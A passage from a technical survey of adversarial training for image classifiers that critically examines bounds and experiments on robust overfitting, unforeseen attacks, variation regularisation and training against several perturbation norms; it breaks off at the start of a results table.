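Dong and colleagues measured diversity as the average Euclidean distance between two perturbed copies of the same image. On 100 test images and an ordinarily trained network, this distance was 1.95 for the simplest version of their learned distribution and 1.56 for PGD with random restarts, with similar attack power. Two independent random corners of the usual CIFAR-10 ball are about 2.46 apart. PGD's results therefore differ between restarts, but the learned distribution spreads a little further. It is less clear whether the extra spread produces worse perturbations. Mądry and colleagues obtained almost the same final loss from 100,000 starting points, which suggests that many different end points are about equally bad.

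They also expected diverse training to flatten the loss around each image. They measured this by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the sharpest upward curvature. It averaged 1.83 for ordinary training, 0.024 for PGD training and between 0.018 and 0.021 for the three versions of distributional training. Nearly all of the flattening therefore comes from adversarial training itself. The further reduction from diverse training is smaller than the reported spread of the values, which is at least 0.027 for each adversarially trained network.

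Regional adversarial training obtains diversity with less computation than distributional training because it needs no separate optimisation for each image. PGD produces a series of intermediate points before the final perturbation, which ordinary adversarial training discards. The regional method builds a region around this path and samples training points from it. It also softens the target labels by an amount that depends on a point's distance, so that perturbed copies in different places affect the network differently. In reported experiments, it consistently improved on standard adversarial training across several benchmarks. However, it samples only near the path PGD has taken, so if that path leads to the wrong part of $S(x)$, the samples will also be in the wrong part.

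Both methods probably train on perturbations with a lower average loss than PGD's final point. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) found, across many datasets and architectures, that robust overfitting appears as the training adversary becomes stronger. A diverse set of perturbations could therefore reduce overfitting simply because it is a weaker adversary. To show that diversity itself helps, an experiment would have to compare a diverse and a concentrated set of perturbations with the same average loss. Dong and colleagues partly address this by reporting similar attack power, but they measured it on a fixed network and did not separate the effects of strength and spread during training.

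### Local dispersion and robust overfitting

Tian and Mao (2023), in *On Robust Overfitting*, found that larger gaps go with more scattered perturbations, which seems to be the opposite of what Qian and colleagues claim. To study why robust overfitting sets in partway through training, they saved the network at chosen checkpoints in a run of PGD training. At each checkpoint, they attacked every training and test image with PGD and stored the perturbed images. They then trained a new network from random weights on the stored training images, with no further attack, until it fitted them perfectly. They used its error on the stored test images to measure how hard it was to generalise from the perturbed data at that checkpoint.

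On CIFAR-10, this error rose from 3.6% at the 80th checkpoint to 23.9% at the 120th, just as robust overfitting began in the original run. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 19% to 49% over the same period, and on a ten-class version of ImageNet it rose from 21.7% to 38.5% between the 20th and 60th checkpoints. On MNIST, where robust overfitting did not occur, the error stayed low throughout. When Tian and Mao increased weight decay on CIFAR-10, the original network's robust gap and the new network's error fell together, even though the two networks share no weights.

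However, the design does not rule out another explanation. Tian and Mao treat the stored training and test images as samples from one distribution. This would be correct if the attacked network were independent of both sets, but that network had been trained on the same training images. Late in training, it resists attacks on most of those images but on far fewer test images, so PGD may alter the two sets in systematically different ways. The new network could then fail on the test images because it rarely saw their kind of perturbation in training, even if neither kind is hard to learn. Attacking a network trained on separate images would distinguish these explanations.

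To explain the rise, Tian and Mao introduced local dispersion. Let $Q(z)$ be the point where PGD ends when it searches the ball around $x$ and starts from $z$, and let $\rho$ and $\rho'$ be independent random points of the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around zero. Then

$$\gamma(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{\rho,\rho'}\,\big\|Q(x+\rho) - Q(x+\rho')\big\|_2^2.$$

This is the average squared distance between the results of two PGD runs on the same image from different random starts. Dong and colleagues measured nearly the same quantity for PGD, but without the square. For a linear classifier with no zero weights, the average is zero whenever PGD takes enough steps to cross the ball, because every run ends in the same corner.

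The theorem assumes that every real image is a "robust anchor" $x$, whose correct label survives all perturbations in the ball, plus uniform random noise. Imagine a training image and a test image that share an anchor. If dispersion is low, the attack moves them to nearly the same place, and a smooth classifier treats them alike. For a loss function with values up to $B$ and Lipschitz constant $\beta$, and $n$ independent samples from the perturbed distribution, the theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the gap between average and expected loss is at most

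$$\frac{2\beta}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\gamma(x,y)} + \frac{2\beta\sqrt D\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt n} + \frac{2B}{\sqrt n}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2}} + 1\right).$$

The bound is valid, but its dispersion term can only make it looser. The theorem concerns one loss function that does not depend on the sample. For such a function, Hoeffding's inequality, a basic result on averages of independent variables, bounds the gap without reference to the attack. With $n = 50{,}000$, $B = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.006, while the third term of the theorem alone is 0.020. A trained network depends on the sample, so neither result applies to it. Covering trained networks requires uniform convergence over a function class, which Tian and Mao leave to future work because their analysis places no restrictions on the class.

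The formula also could not account for the size of the effect. Each coordinate of the perturbation lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, so its variance is at most $\varepsilon^2$ and $\gamma$ is at most $2D\varepsilon^2$. The first term is therefore at most $\sqrt2$ times the second. If $\beta$ stays the same, raising dispersion from zero to its maximum multiplies the sum of these two terms by at most 2.4, whereas the measured error on CIFAR-10 rose more than sixfold.

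Tian and Mao estimated dispersion from 250 pairs of starting points per image. During training, it rose on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the reduced ImageNet and fell on MNIST, moving in the same direction as the new network's error on each dataset. Two related quantities do not distinguish MNIST from the datasets with robust overfitting, because the average distance between an image and its perturbed copies fell on all four datasets and the angle between perturbed copies widened on all four. The link between dispersion and error is an empirical pattern, observed on only four datasets.

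The falling distance helps to interpret the rise in dispersion. The average squared length of the perturbations equals the squared length of their mean plus half the dispersion. If the perturbations get shorter while dispersion grows, their mean must be shrinking, and PGD runs from different starts produce perturbations that point in less similar directions. Tian and Mao conjecture that the network bends its decision boundary into more complicated shapes to memorise the perturbed training images, so that nearby starting points lead to different parts of the boundary.

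On this reading, dispersion is a symptom of a complicated boundary and does not contradict Qian and colleagues. They propose deliberately spreading out the training perturbations, whereas Tian and Mao measure how far the perturbations from an unmodified attack spread on a network that is already overfitting. High dispersion in that measurement does not imply that deliberate spreading would do harm. Tian and Mao's data do not support the idea that diversity helps, either. Their perturbations became more scattered as generalisation got worse, so crowding alone is unlikely to explain robust overfitting. A direct test would train otherwise identical networks with different amounts of imposed spread, for instance by changing $\lambda$ in distributional training, and compare their sample gaps under AutoAttack.

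### What a bound on the average error proves

Training on randomly chosen members of $S(x)$ lowers the *average* error over the set, and some theorems bound this quantity directly. If $U(x)$ is a fixed distribution over $S(x)$, such as the uniform one, the average error of a classifier $f$ is

$$A(f) = \Pr_{(x,y),\; x' \sim U(x)}\big[f(x') \neq y\big].$$

The average error over random perturbations is easy to bound because it is an ordinary error rate. Drawing an example and then one random perturbation of it gives an independent sample from a new data distribution, so the standard theorems apply with the VC dimension unchanged. The average error is also easy to measure on new data. If a network makes no mistakes on 10,000 fresh images, each with one random perturbation, its average error is below 0.03% with 95% confidence.

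Its robust error could still be 100%. For example, the earlier linear classifier with 3,072 equal weights might have a margin on every image that is just under half of what the worst corner subtracts. The worst corner would then change every prediction. A random corner would change a prediction only if it pushed about three quarters of the coordinates in the harmful direction, which has probability below $10^{-166}$ by Hoeffding's inequality. No feasible number of random tests would reveal the problem, because the average gives the worst members of $S(x)$ almost no weight.

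Robust error and average error are closer when the perturbation set is small. If the attacker has $k$ options and $U$ is uniform over them, any image with at least one misclassified option has an average error of at least $1/k$, so $R_S(f) \le k\,A(f)$. With a thousand options and an average error of 0.01%, robust error is at most 10%. The usual ball around a CIFAR-10 image contains $17^{3072}$ options, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

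Viallard, Vidot and colleagues proved PAC-Bayes bounds in 2021 for the average error and for a stricter measure, the probability that at least one of $m$ random perturbations fools the network. The stricter measure detects moderately rare bad perturbations, but testing a million perturbations raises the failure probability at most a millionfold, from $10^{-166}$ to $10^{-160}$ in the linear example. In the benchmark results quoted earlier, for example, the network trained on the worst of several random changes misclassified every test image under AutoAttack.

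Changing the distribution can also invalidate an average-case guarantee. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026), which certifies how often random perturbations cause failures, gives a rule for transferring such a certificate. Let $P_u$ be the uniform distribution on a box of volume $V$, and let $P$ be another distribution whose density in the box is at most $C$ and which puts probability at most $\epsilon_0$ outside the box. For any failure event $F$,

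$$P(F) \le C\,V\,P_u(F) + \epsilon_0.$$

If $P$ is uniform on the box, then $CV = 1$ and the bound on the failure rate under $P_u$ also holds under $P$. If $P$ is instead uniform over half of the range of each coordinate, its density is $2^D$ times higher, so for $D = 20$ the factor $CV$ is about a million. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 10% under $P$, the developer would then have to show a rate of about one in ten million under $P_u$. The rule gives no guarantee against an attacker who always uses the single worst perturbation, because that attacker's distribution has no finite density.

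A distributional adversarial loss lets the attacker choose, for each input, the worst distribution from a given family. If the family has one member, the loss is an average error, and if it includes every distribution that puts all its probability on one point of $S(x)$, the loss is the robust error. Families between these extremes describe attackers with imprecise control over the perturbation, and the inner step of distributional training solves a problem of this kind. PAC-Bayes theory does not require averaging over perturbations. Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, average over random networks instead and bound the adversarial risk itself.

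## Bounds for attacks from outside the trained perturbation set

Every guarantee so far covers an attacker who chooses perturbations from the set $S$ used in training. Bounding the threat-model gap for a wider set $T$ also requires an assumption that links a network's behaviour on $S$ to its behaviour on $T$. Dai and colleagues proposed one in 2022, in the paper that defined unforeseen adversaries, and gave what was, to their knowledge, the first bound on the gap.

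### Variation and the threat-model bound

They treat a network as two parts, $f = g \circ h$. The feature extractor $h$ turns an image into a vector of features, and the top-level classifier $g$ turns those features into one score per class. The variation of $h$ over a perturbation set $N$ is the expected largest distance between the features of two members of the same set:

$$V(h,N) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{x_1,x_2 \in N(x)} \|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2.$$

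The theorem concerns loss rather than error. Let $\mathcal L_N(f)$ be the expected value of the highest loss in $N(x)$. Assume that $T(x)$ contains $S(x)$, that the loss changes by at most $\rho$ times the change in the scores, and that the scores change by at most $\sigma$ times the change in the features. Then

$$\mathcal L_T(f) - \mathcal L_S(f) \le \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T).$$

To prove the theorem, let $x_1$ be the point of $T(x)$ with the highest loss for a given example $x$, and let $x_2$ be the point of $S(x)$ with the highest loss. The two losses differ by at most $\rho\sigma\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2$. Both points lie in $T(x)$, because $T(x)$ contains $S(x)$, so $\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2$ is at most the largest distance between the features of any two members of $T(x)$. Averaging over examples gives the theorem.

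The right-hand side does not contain $S$ at all. The bound is the same whether the developer trained on nearly all of $T$ or only on unaltered images. Even when $S = T$ and the gap is zero, the bound remains positive. Dai and colleagues point this out and give a tighter version in their appendix. The highest loss in $S(x)$ is at least the loss at any chosen point of $S(x)$, so one can compare $x_1$ with the point of $S(x)$ whose features are closest to its own:

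$$\mathcal L_T(f) - \mathcal L_S(f) \le \rho\,\sigma\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{u\in T(x)}\;\min_{v\in S(x)}\|h(u)-h(v)\|_2\Big].$$

This expression is the directed Hausdorff distance between the two sets of features, and it is zero when $S = T$. But a developer who does not know $T$ cannot compute either bound.

### Expansion functions

To link the bound to training, Dai and colleagues borrowed a concept from work by Ye and colleagues (2021) on domain generalisation, the problem of training on data from some sources and testing on data from others. An expansion function $s$ is an increasing function with $s(v) \ge v$ that tends to $s(0) = 0$ as $v$ shrinks, and satisfies

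$$V(h,T) \le s\big(V(h,S)\big)$$

for every feature extractor $h$ in the class. If one exists, the threat-model gap is at most $\rho\,\sigma\,s(V(h,S))$. The developer can measure and reduce $V(h,S)$ without knowing $T$, and because $s$ is increasing, the bound shrinks as well.

Two one-dimensional cases show when this works. Take the single input $x = 0$, with $S = [-1,1]$ and $T = [-2,2]$. A linear feature $h(z) = wz$ with $w > 0$ ranges from $-w$ to $w$ on $S$ and from $-2w$ to $2w$ on $T$. Its variation is $2w$ on $S$ and $4w$ on $T$, so $s(v) = 2v$ is an expansion function for all linear features. (The Hausdorff version of the bound uses $w$ instead of $4w$.)

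The feature $h(z) = M\max(0, |z|-1)$ is flat on $S$ and rises with slope $M$ outside it, so its variation is zero on $S$ and $M$ on $T$. An expansion function would need $s(0) \ge M$, but $s(0)$ must be zero, so none exists for a class that contains such a feature. If the class limits how steep its features can be, their variation on $T$ is still finite, but reducing the variation on $S$ does not bring it to zero. If slopes are unbounded, no guarantee follows. A classifier that gives the correct label exactly when $h(z) < \tfrac12$ has no robust error under $S$, but has 100% robust error under $T$ if $M > \tfrac12$.

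Ordinary training is an extreme case of the same problem. Its perturbation set $S(x)$ contains only $x$, so every feature extractor has zero variation on $S$, however much it varies outside $S$.

Dai and colleagues proved that, for linear feature extractors, an expansion function exists between balls of different norms and radii. Their proof assumes that the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which the extractor can stretch a vector is at most a constant $B$. A shorter argument doesn't need this assumption. The variation of a linear extractor over a ball is proportional to the radius, so if $T$ fits inside a copy of $S$ enlarged $c$ times, the variation over $T$ is at most $c$ times the variation over $S$. When the $\ell_\infty$ radius doubles from 8/255 to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 images, this gives a factor of 2, whereas the published formula gives $2B\sqrt{3072}$, which is about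 111 or more. When the set changes from an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.01 to an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.05 in $D$ dimensions, the factor is $5\sqrt D$, which is 25 for 25 dimensions and 50 for 100. Dai and colleagues measured about 21 and 39 in these two cases on randomly drawn linear extractors.

They give no proof for deep networks, but they measured the variation of 315 saved versions of adversarially trained ResNet-18s on several pairs of source and target sets. For each pair of $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ sets, a straight line through the origin with a fairly small slope lay above all the points. They suggest that this happens because neural networks are piecewise linear. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the flat-then-rising feature is also piecewise linear, and a network with two ReLU units can compute it exactly. A line above 315 points also doesn't establish an expansion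 function for the class, since some line through the origin lies above any finite set of networks with non-zero source variation. Still, the measurements suggest that adversarial training seldom produces networks like the counterexample.

### Variation regularisation

If an expansion function exists, penalising source variation during training should reduce the threat-model gap. Dai and colleagues therefore added it to the objective of adversarial training:

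$$\min_f \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)} L(f(x'),y_i) + \lambda \max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2\Big].$$

To estimate the second maximum, they start from two random points of $S(x_i)$ and move both with PGD to push their features apart. In the main experiments, the features are the class scores, so $g$ is the identity and $\sigma = 1$.

Each model was trained against perturbations in an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.5 or an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255, then tested against the union of that ball and another attack. The other attacks were larger $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ balls, StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly, and Recolor, which changes an image's colours. The table gives accuracy for ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. The last row is union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under every attack.

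| Test | $\ell_2$ source, $\lambda=0$ | $\ell_2$ source, $\lambda=1$ | $\ell_\infty$ source, $\lambda=0$ | $\ell_\infty$ source, $\lambda=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 88.49% | 85.21% | 82.83% | 72.91% |
| Source attack | 66.65% | 67.38% | 47.47% | 48.84% |
| Source and $\ell_\infty$, radius 12/255 | 6.44% | 13.43% | 28.09% | 33.69% |
| Source and $\ell_2$, radius 1 | 34.72% | 40.74% | 24.94% | 24.38% |
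| Source and StAdv | 0.76% | 34.40% | 4.38% | 18.62% |
| All attacks | 0.33% | 11.77% | 2.48% | 12.59% |

Averaged over three random seeds, union accuracy rose from 0.52% to 11.58% for the $\ell_2$ source and from 2.16% to 13.35% for the $\ell_\infty$ source, gains far larger than the variation between training runs. Most of the threat-model gap remains, however. The difference between source accuracy and union accuracy falls from 66 points to 56 for the $\ell_2$ source and from 45 to 36 for the $\ell_\infty$ source. A ResNet-18 that Dai and colleagues trained directly on all the target attacks reached 27.23% union accuracy and 77.81% accuracy on unaltered images.

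The drop in ordinary accuracy from regularisation depends strongly on the source set. It is 3 points for the $\ell_2$ ball and 10 for the $\ell_\infty$ ball, with similar gains in union accuracy. With a weaker penalty of $\lambda = 0.3$, the $\ell_\infty$ network has 79.36% accuracy on unaltered images but only 8.28% under all attacks. The gain in union accuracy also varies with the architecture. For $\ell_\infty$ training on CIFAR-10, union accuracy rose from 1.10% to 14.72% with a Wide ResNet, but only from 4.35% to 6.83% with a VGG-16.

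The results for the spatial and colour attacks are less certain than those for the larger balls, which Dai and colleagues evaluated with AutoAttack. They report 67.30% accuracy for the regularised $\ell_2$ network on the union of its source set with Recolor, but 60.07% on Recolor alone in a separate comparison. Accuracy on a union cannot exceed accuracy on one of its members, so the two evaluations must have differed. Union accuracy in the separate comparison is 11.27%, which hardly changes the main result. Results for these attacks can also depend on the number of search steps. A network trained on Recolor without regularisation scored 86.62% against a 10-step attack and 39.11% against a 100-step one. A stronger search might therefore reduce the largest gain in the table, which is on StAdv.

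Dai and colleagues also combined the penalty with perceptual adversarial training, whose source set contains all images within some distance of the original according to LPIPS, a learned measure of visual similarity. At a radius of 0.5, the penalty raised union accuracy from 2.1% to 24.9%, but accuracy in the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255 fell from 38.8% to 31.4%. Doubling the source radius without the penalty gave slightly higher union accuracy, 27.8%, but accuracy on unaltered images was 71.6%, compared with 85.1% for the regularised network at the smaller radius. Adding the penalty at the larger radius raised union accuracy by only one percentage point.

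Variation regularisation can triple the computation needed for training because it adds a second search for each image. With a single PGD step for both searches, training with $\lambda = 1$ still reached 10.09% union accuracy for the $\ell_2$ source. Using single steps failed for the $\ell_\infty$ source, where one-step adversarial training performs poorly even without the regularisation.

### How well the bound predicts the loss

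Dai and colleagues warn that their bounds can be quite loose and may predict the loss under unforeseen attacks poorly. They tested this by inserting the slopes of their fitted lines into the bound. Cross-entropy changes by at most $\sqrt2$ times the change in the scores, so $\rho = \sqrt 2$. The unregularised $\ell_\infty$ network has a source loss of 0.93 and a source variation of 4.90, and the reported prediction for the doubled radius implies a slope of about 1.72. The predicted target loss is then

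$$0.93 + \sqrt2 \times 1.72 \times 4.90 \approx 12.85,$$

but the measured loss was 2.44. The next table compares predicted and measured losses for four ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10.

| Source set | Target set | Penalty | Predicted loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | $\ell_\infty$, 16/255 | no | 12.85 | 2.44 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | $\ell_\infty$, 16/255 | yes | 3.64 | 1.76 |
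| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | no | 18.52 | 2.65 |
| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | yes | 5.38 | 1.77 |
| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | $\ell_2$, 1 | no | 1.91 | 1.93 |
| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | $\ell_2$, 1 | yes | 1.16 | 1.51 |

None of these predictions guarantees any robustness. When a network misclassifies an image, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. An average loss therefore rules out a robust error of 100% only if it is below 0.69, and the lowest prediction in the table is 1.16.

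In the last two rows the measured loss exceeds the predicted loss, so the prediction is not a true upper bound. PGD may have underestimated the variation, since any search gives only a lower bound on a maximum. A slope fitted to such estimates may not give a valid bound, even for the networks used to fit it.

The penalty reduces the loss gap, but a smaller loss gap is weak evidence of robustness. A network can lower its variation fivefold by dividing all its scores by five, without changing any decision. The losses on different perturbations then move closer together while the robust error stays the same. The source variation of the $\ell_\infty$ network fell from 4.90 to 0.98 under regularisation, and part of this fall could be rescaling. The gains in accuracy are better evidence, because rescaling cannot produce them if the attacks are strong enough.

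### Later bounds and simpler penalties

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, removed the requirement that $T$ contain $S$. Let $h$ now stand for the class scores and assume that the loss lies between 0 and $B$. For $n$ images drawn independently of the network, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the difference between $\mathcal L_T$ and $\mathcal L_S$ is at most

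$$\frac{\rho}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x_i)\|_2+\max_{x'\in T(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x_i)\|_2\Big)+B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The proof compares the worst point of each set with the unaltered image instead of comparing the two worst points with each other. By the triangle inequality, the scores at those two points differ by at most the sum of their distances from the clean scores. The square-root term accounts for sampling error and is 0.014 for 10,000 images, $B = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. In the one-dimensional example with a linear feature, the two maxima add up to $3w$, which is tighter than the $4w$ of the 2022 theorem but looser than the $w$ of its Hausdorff version.

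The new bound still contains a maximum over the unknown set $T$, and for the flat-then-rising feature it is again proportional to $M$. It also requires images not used in training, whereas the penalty it motivates uses the training images. The assumptions on the loss exclude cross-entropy, which has no upper limit, and the zero-one error, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary. The ramp loss from the section on uniform convergence satisfies both assumptions.

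The bound gives a reason to penalise the largest distance between the scores of an image and those of its perturbed copies. Dai and colleagues compared this penalty with variation regularisation and with two alternatives that need less computation, which measure how much the scores change when random noise is added to the image. They trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and tested them on 12 attack types, including artificial snow, wood-grain patterns and JPEG artefacts.

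| Penalty | Source accuracy, $\ell_2$ | Union accuracy, $\ell_2$ | Source accuracy, $\ell_\infty$ | Union accuracy, $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.02% | 0.10% | 50.98% | 1.31% |
| Variation | 70.38% | 5.40% | 51.53% | 5.08% |
| Distance from clean scores | 70.29% | 5.94% | 51.47% | 5.52% |
| Uniform noise | 66.66% | 6.23% | 40.59% | 8.36% |
| Gaussian noise | 68.19% | 4.18% | 46.12% | 6.28% |

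Uniform noise gave the highest union accuracy for both source sets, though all the union accuracies were below 9%. It also lowered accuracy on the source attack, by 10 points for the $\ell_\infty$ ball. The gain in union accuracy fits poorly with the theory, because random points estimate a maximum over $S$ poorly in high dimensions. One possible reason, which the experiment does not test, is that the noise reaches beyond $S$. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 per coordinate has a typical length of about 11 on a CIFAR-10 image, while the $\ell_2$ source ball has a radius of 0.5. A noise penalty therefore discourages steep changes outside $S$, which source variation does not measure.

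Dai and colleagues' 2025 paper is mainly about updating a deployed network as new attacks appear. When they fine-tuned an $\ell_2$-trained network on StAdv alone, its accuracy on $\ell_2$ attacks fell by 24 points, compared with 8 points when they used the distance penalty in both phases of training. This is consistent with the theorem, which suggests that small changes in the scores keep the losses under two attacks close, regardless of which attack the network was trained on first.

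The same ideas have been applied to other problems. *MiraGe* (2025) adapts the variation bounds of Ye and colleagues to the detection of AI-generated images, where a detector must generalise to image generators it did not meet in training. Its definition of a learnable problem still includes the difficult assumption that an expansion function exists. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) bounds a language model's vulnerability by one minus its robustness, but only for attacks that stay inside a ball around the input. Prompt injections and jailbreaks, which use hostile text to override a model's instructions or its safety training, fall outside the ball. For these attacks, the paper proposes a formula fitted to data and does not claim a rigorous bound.

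### Learning from an attacker

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, studied a learner who does not know $T$ but can consult an attacker who does, which they call a perfect attack oracle. Given a classifier and a labelled example, the oracle either confirms that the classifier is correct on all of $T(x)$ or returns a member of $T(x)$ that the classifier gets wrong. The learner trains against the same set it will face later, so there is no threat-model gap to bound. The guarantee needs no expansion function and holds for every $T$, provided some classifier in the class has no robust error under that $T$.

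Their simplest algorithm uses an online learner, which receives examples one at a time and updates its classifier after each mistake. For each training example, the algorithm calls the oracle to attack the current classifier and passes any successful perturbation to the online learner with its correct label. It repeats this over the training set until a full pass produces no successful attack.

The Littlestone dimension of the class, written $\Lambda$ here, limits the number of queries the algorithm needs. It is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best online learner when some classifier in the class fits all the examples. Each successful attack is a mistake, so at most $\Lambda$ attacks succeed, and with $n$ training examples the algorithm needs at most $n(\Lambda+1)$ queries. Montasser and colleagues proved that a sample of order $(\Lambda + \log(1/\delta))/\eta$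 gives a robust error of at most $\eta$ on new data.

For example, suppose a classifier labels an image by whether its brightness exceeds a threshold, which can take 256 possible values. This class of classifiers has VC dimension 1, and $\Lambda = 8$ because in the worst case each mistake rules out only half of the remaining thresholds, as in a binary search. With 1,000 training examples, the algorithm makes at most 8 corrections and 9,000 queries.

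If the threshold can be any real number, the VC dimension is still 1, but $\Lambda$ is infinite because an opponent can halve the interval forever. Montasser and colleagues proved that a class is robustly learnable from a perfect attack oracle if and only if $\Lambda$ is finite. Linear classifiers with real weights are therefore not robustly learnable from such an oracle, but they are when the learner knows the perturbation set $T$, because their VC dimension is finite.

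A stored network has finitely many possible weight settings, so its $\Lambda$ is finite but very large. A learner that always predicts with the majority of the remaining classifiers eliminates at least half of them with each mistake, so $\Lambda$ is at most the number of bits in the weights. Ten million 32-bit weights have 320 million bits, which gives a sample size of order $320\text{ million}/\eta$. A more complicated algorithm needs a sample of order only $d\,(d^*)^2/\eta$, up to logarithmic factors, but its bound on the number of queries is exponential in $(d\,d^*)^2$.

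Perfect oracles are also generally intractable, and practical attacks such as PGD miss errors. With an imperfect attacker, Montasser and colleagues can guarantee a low error only against future attacks from that same attacker. Their method keeps updating an online learner until one classifier has survived enough attacks in a row. A classifier that the attacker fools on more than a share $\eta$ of examples survives $k$ fresh attacks with probability at most $e^{-\eta k}$, and the learner goes through at most $\Lambda+1$ classifiers. It is therefore enough to require

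$$k = \frac1\eta\ln\frac{\Lambda+1}{\delta}$$

consecutive survivals. For the 256 thresholds, with $\eta = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 520, and the whole procedure takes at most 4,680 attacks. The result does not cover a stronger attacker, even one limited to the same perturbation set.

A learner that keeps updating after deployment can also handle attackers who change their methods. If it receives the true label after each successful attack, and some classifier in the class resists every attack, then at most $\Lambda$ attacks succeed in total. For the 256 thresholds, the best online learner is fooled at most 8 times. No learner can guarantee fewer than 4, even given the exact distribution of unaltered images.

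## Experiments on training with several kinds of attack

A developer who cannot bound the threat-model gap can try to shrink it by training on several known kinds of perturbation. If these kinds have perturbation sets $S_1, \dots, S_k$, the training set of perturbations becomes their union, $S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_k$. The threat-model gap then disappears for any attacker who stays within the union, but it remains for attacks outside it, and the sample gap may grow. Experiments therefore need to measure accuracy separately on attacks used in training and attacks left out, and to compare accuracy on training data with accuracy on test data.

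Most of these experiments report union accuracy, but the term does not always mean the share of images classified correctly under every attack. *Generalist++* (2025) defines "union" as the average of the accuracies under $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks. For a network with accuracies of 28.3% and 61.6%, that average is 45.0%, but the share of images it classifies correctly under both attacks cannot exceed 28.3%.

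### Training on several norms

Early work combined $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ balls with $\ell_1$ balls. An $\ell_1$ ball limits the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates, so the attacker can change a few pixels drastically. Networks trained on attacks in one norm are often weak against attacks in another. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard for $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ robustness. Their accuracy averaged over several norms was 12.3 points below their $\ell_\infty$ accuracy, and their accuracy in the worst norm was 23.5 points below it. For networks trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the worst norm was consistently $\ell_1$.

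Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, compared two ways to train on a union of perturbation sets. Both run one attack per set on every training image. The "avg" strategy trains on all the resulting copies, and the "max" strategy trains only on the copy with the highest loss. If every attack finds the worst point of its own set, "max" minimises the exact robust loss on the union. For both strategies, the computation needed to generate attacks grows in proportion to the number of sets.

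The CIFAR-10 experiments used fairly small balls, with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 4/255 and an $\ell_1$ radius of 2000/255, or about 7.8. A network trained only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks had 71.0% accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 16.4% against $\ell_1$ attacks. One trained only on $\ell_1$ attacks had 66.2% accuracy against $\ell_1$ attacks. The "max" network reached 65.7% on $\ell_\infty$, 62.5% on $\ell_1$ and 61.1% on the union. Compared with training on each attack alone, covering both lowered accuracy by 5.3 points on $\ell_\infty$ and 3.7 points on $\ell_1$.

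The sample gap seems to have grown too. Tramèr and Boneh report that both multi-attack networks reached 100% training accuracy. If this means accuracy under the training attacks, the "max" network has a measured gap of 34.3 points on $\ell_\infty$ and 37.5 on $\ell_1$. The single-attack networks have gaps of at most 29.0 and 33.8 points, since training accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the network memorises more because it fails to find features that resist both attacks. Part of the difference could also be attack gap, because the test attacks, with 100 steps and 20 restarts, may be stronger than the training attacks. The main results of the later studies below are all test accuracies, which do not separate the sample gap from training error.

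Tramèr and Boneh also proved that some trade-off between robustness to different attacks is unavoidable in a simple data model. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One coordinate $x_0$ equals $y$ with probability $p_0$, and each of the other $d$ coordinates is Gaussian with variance 1 and a small mean $y\eta$. An $\ell_1$ attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the sign of $x_0$. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with radius $2\eta$ can shift all the other means from $y\eta$ to $-y\eta$.

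A positive example after the $\ell_\infty$ attack has the same distribution as a negative example after the $\ell_1$ attack, because in both cases $x_0$ is $+1$ with probability $p_0$ and the other coordinates have mean $-\eta$. A classifier that labels a fraction $q$ of such inputs positive is wrong on $1-q$ of the positive examples and $q$ of the negative ones, and these errors sum to 1. The same holds with the labels exchanged. The average of the two robust errors is therefore at least 50%, so no classifier does better on this average than one that ignores the image. Real images are less extreme, as the 61.1% on CIFAR-10 shows.

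Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, replaced the separate attacks with a single one called multi steepest descent (MSD). At each step, MSD computes one candidate move per norm from the current perturbation, projects each candidate into the ball for its norm, and continues from the candidate with the highest loss, so it can switch norms between steps. The table gives accuracies for a ResNet-18 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with radii of 0.03 for $\ell_\infty$, 0.5 for $\ell_2$ and 12 for $\ell_1$.

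| Training | Unaltered | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
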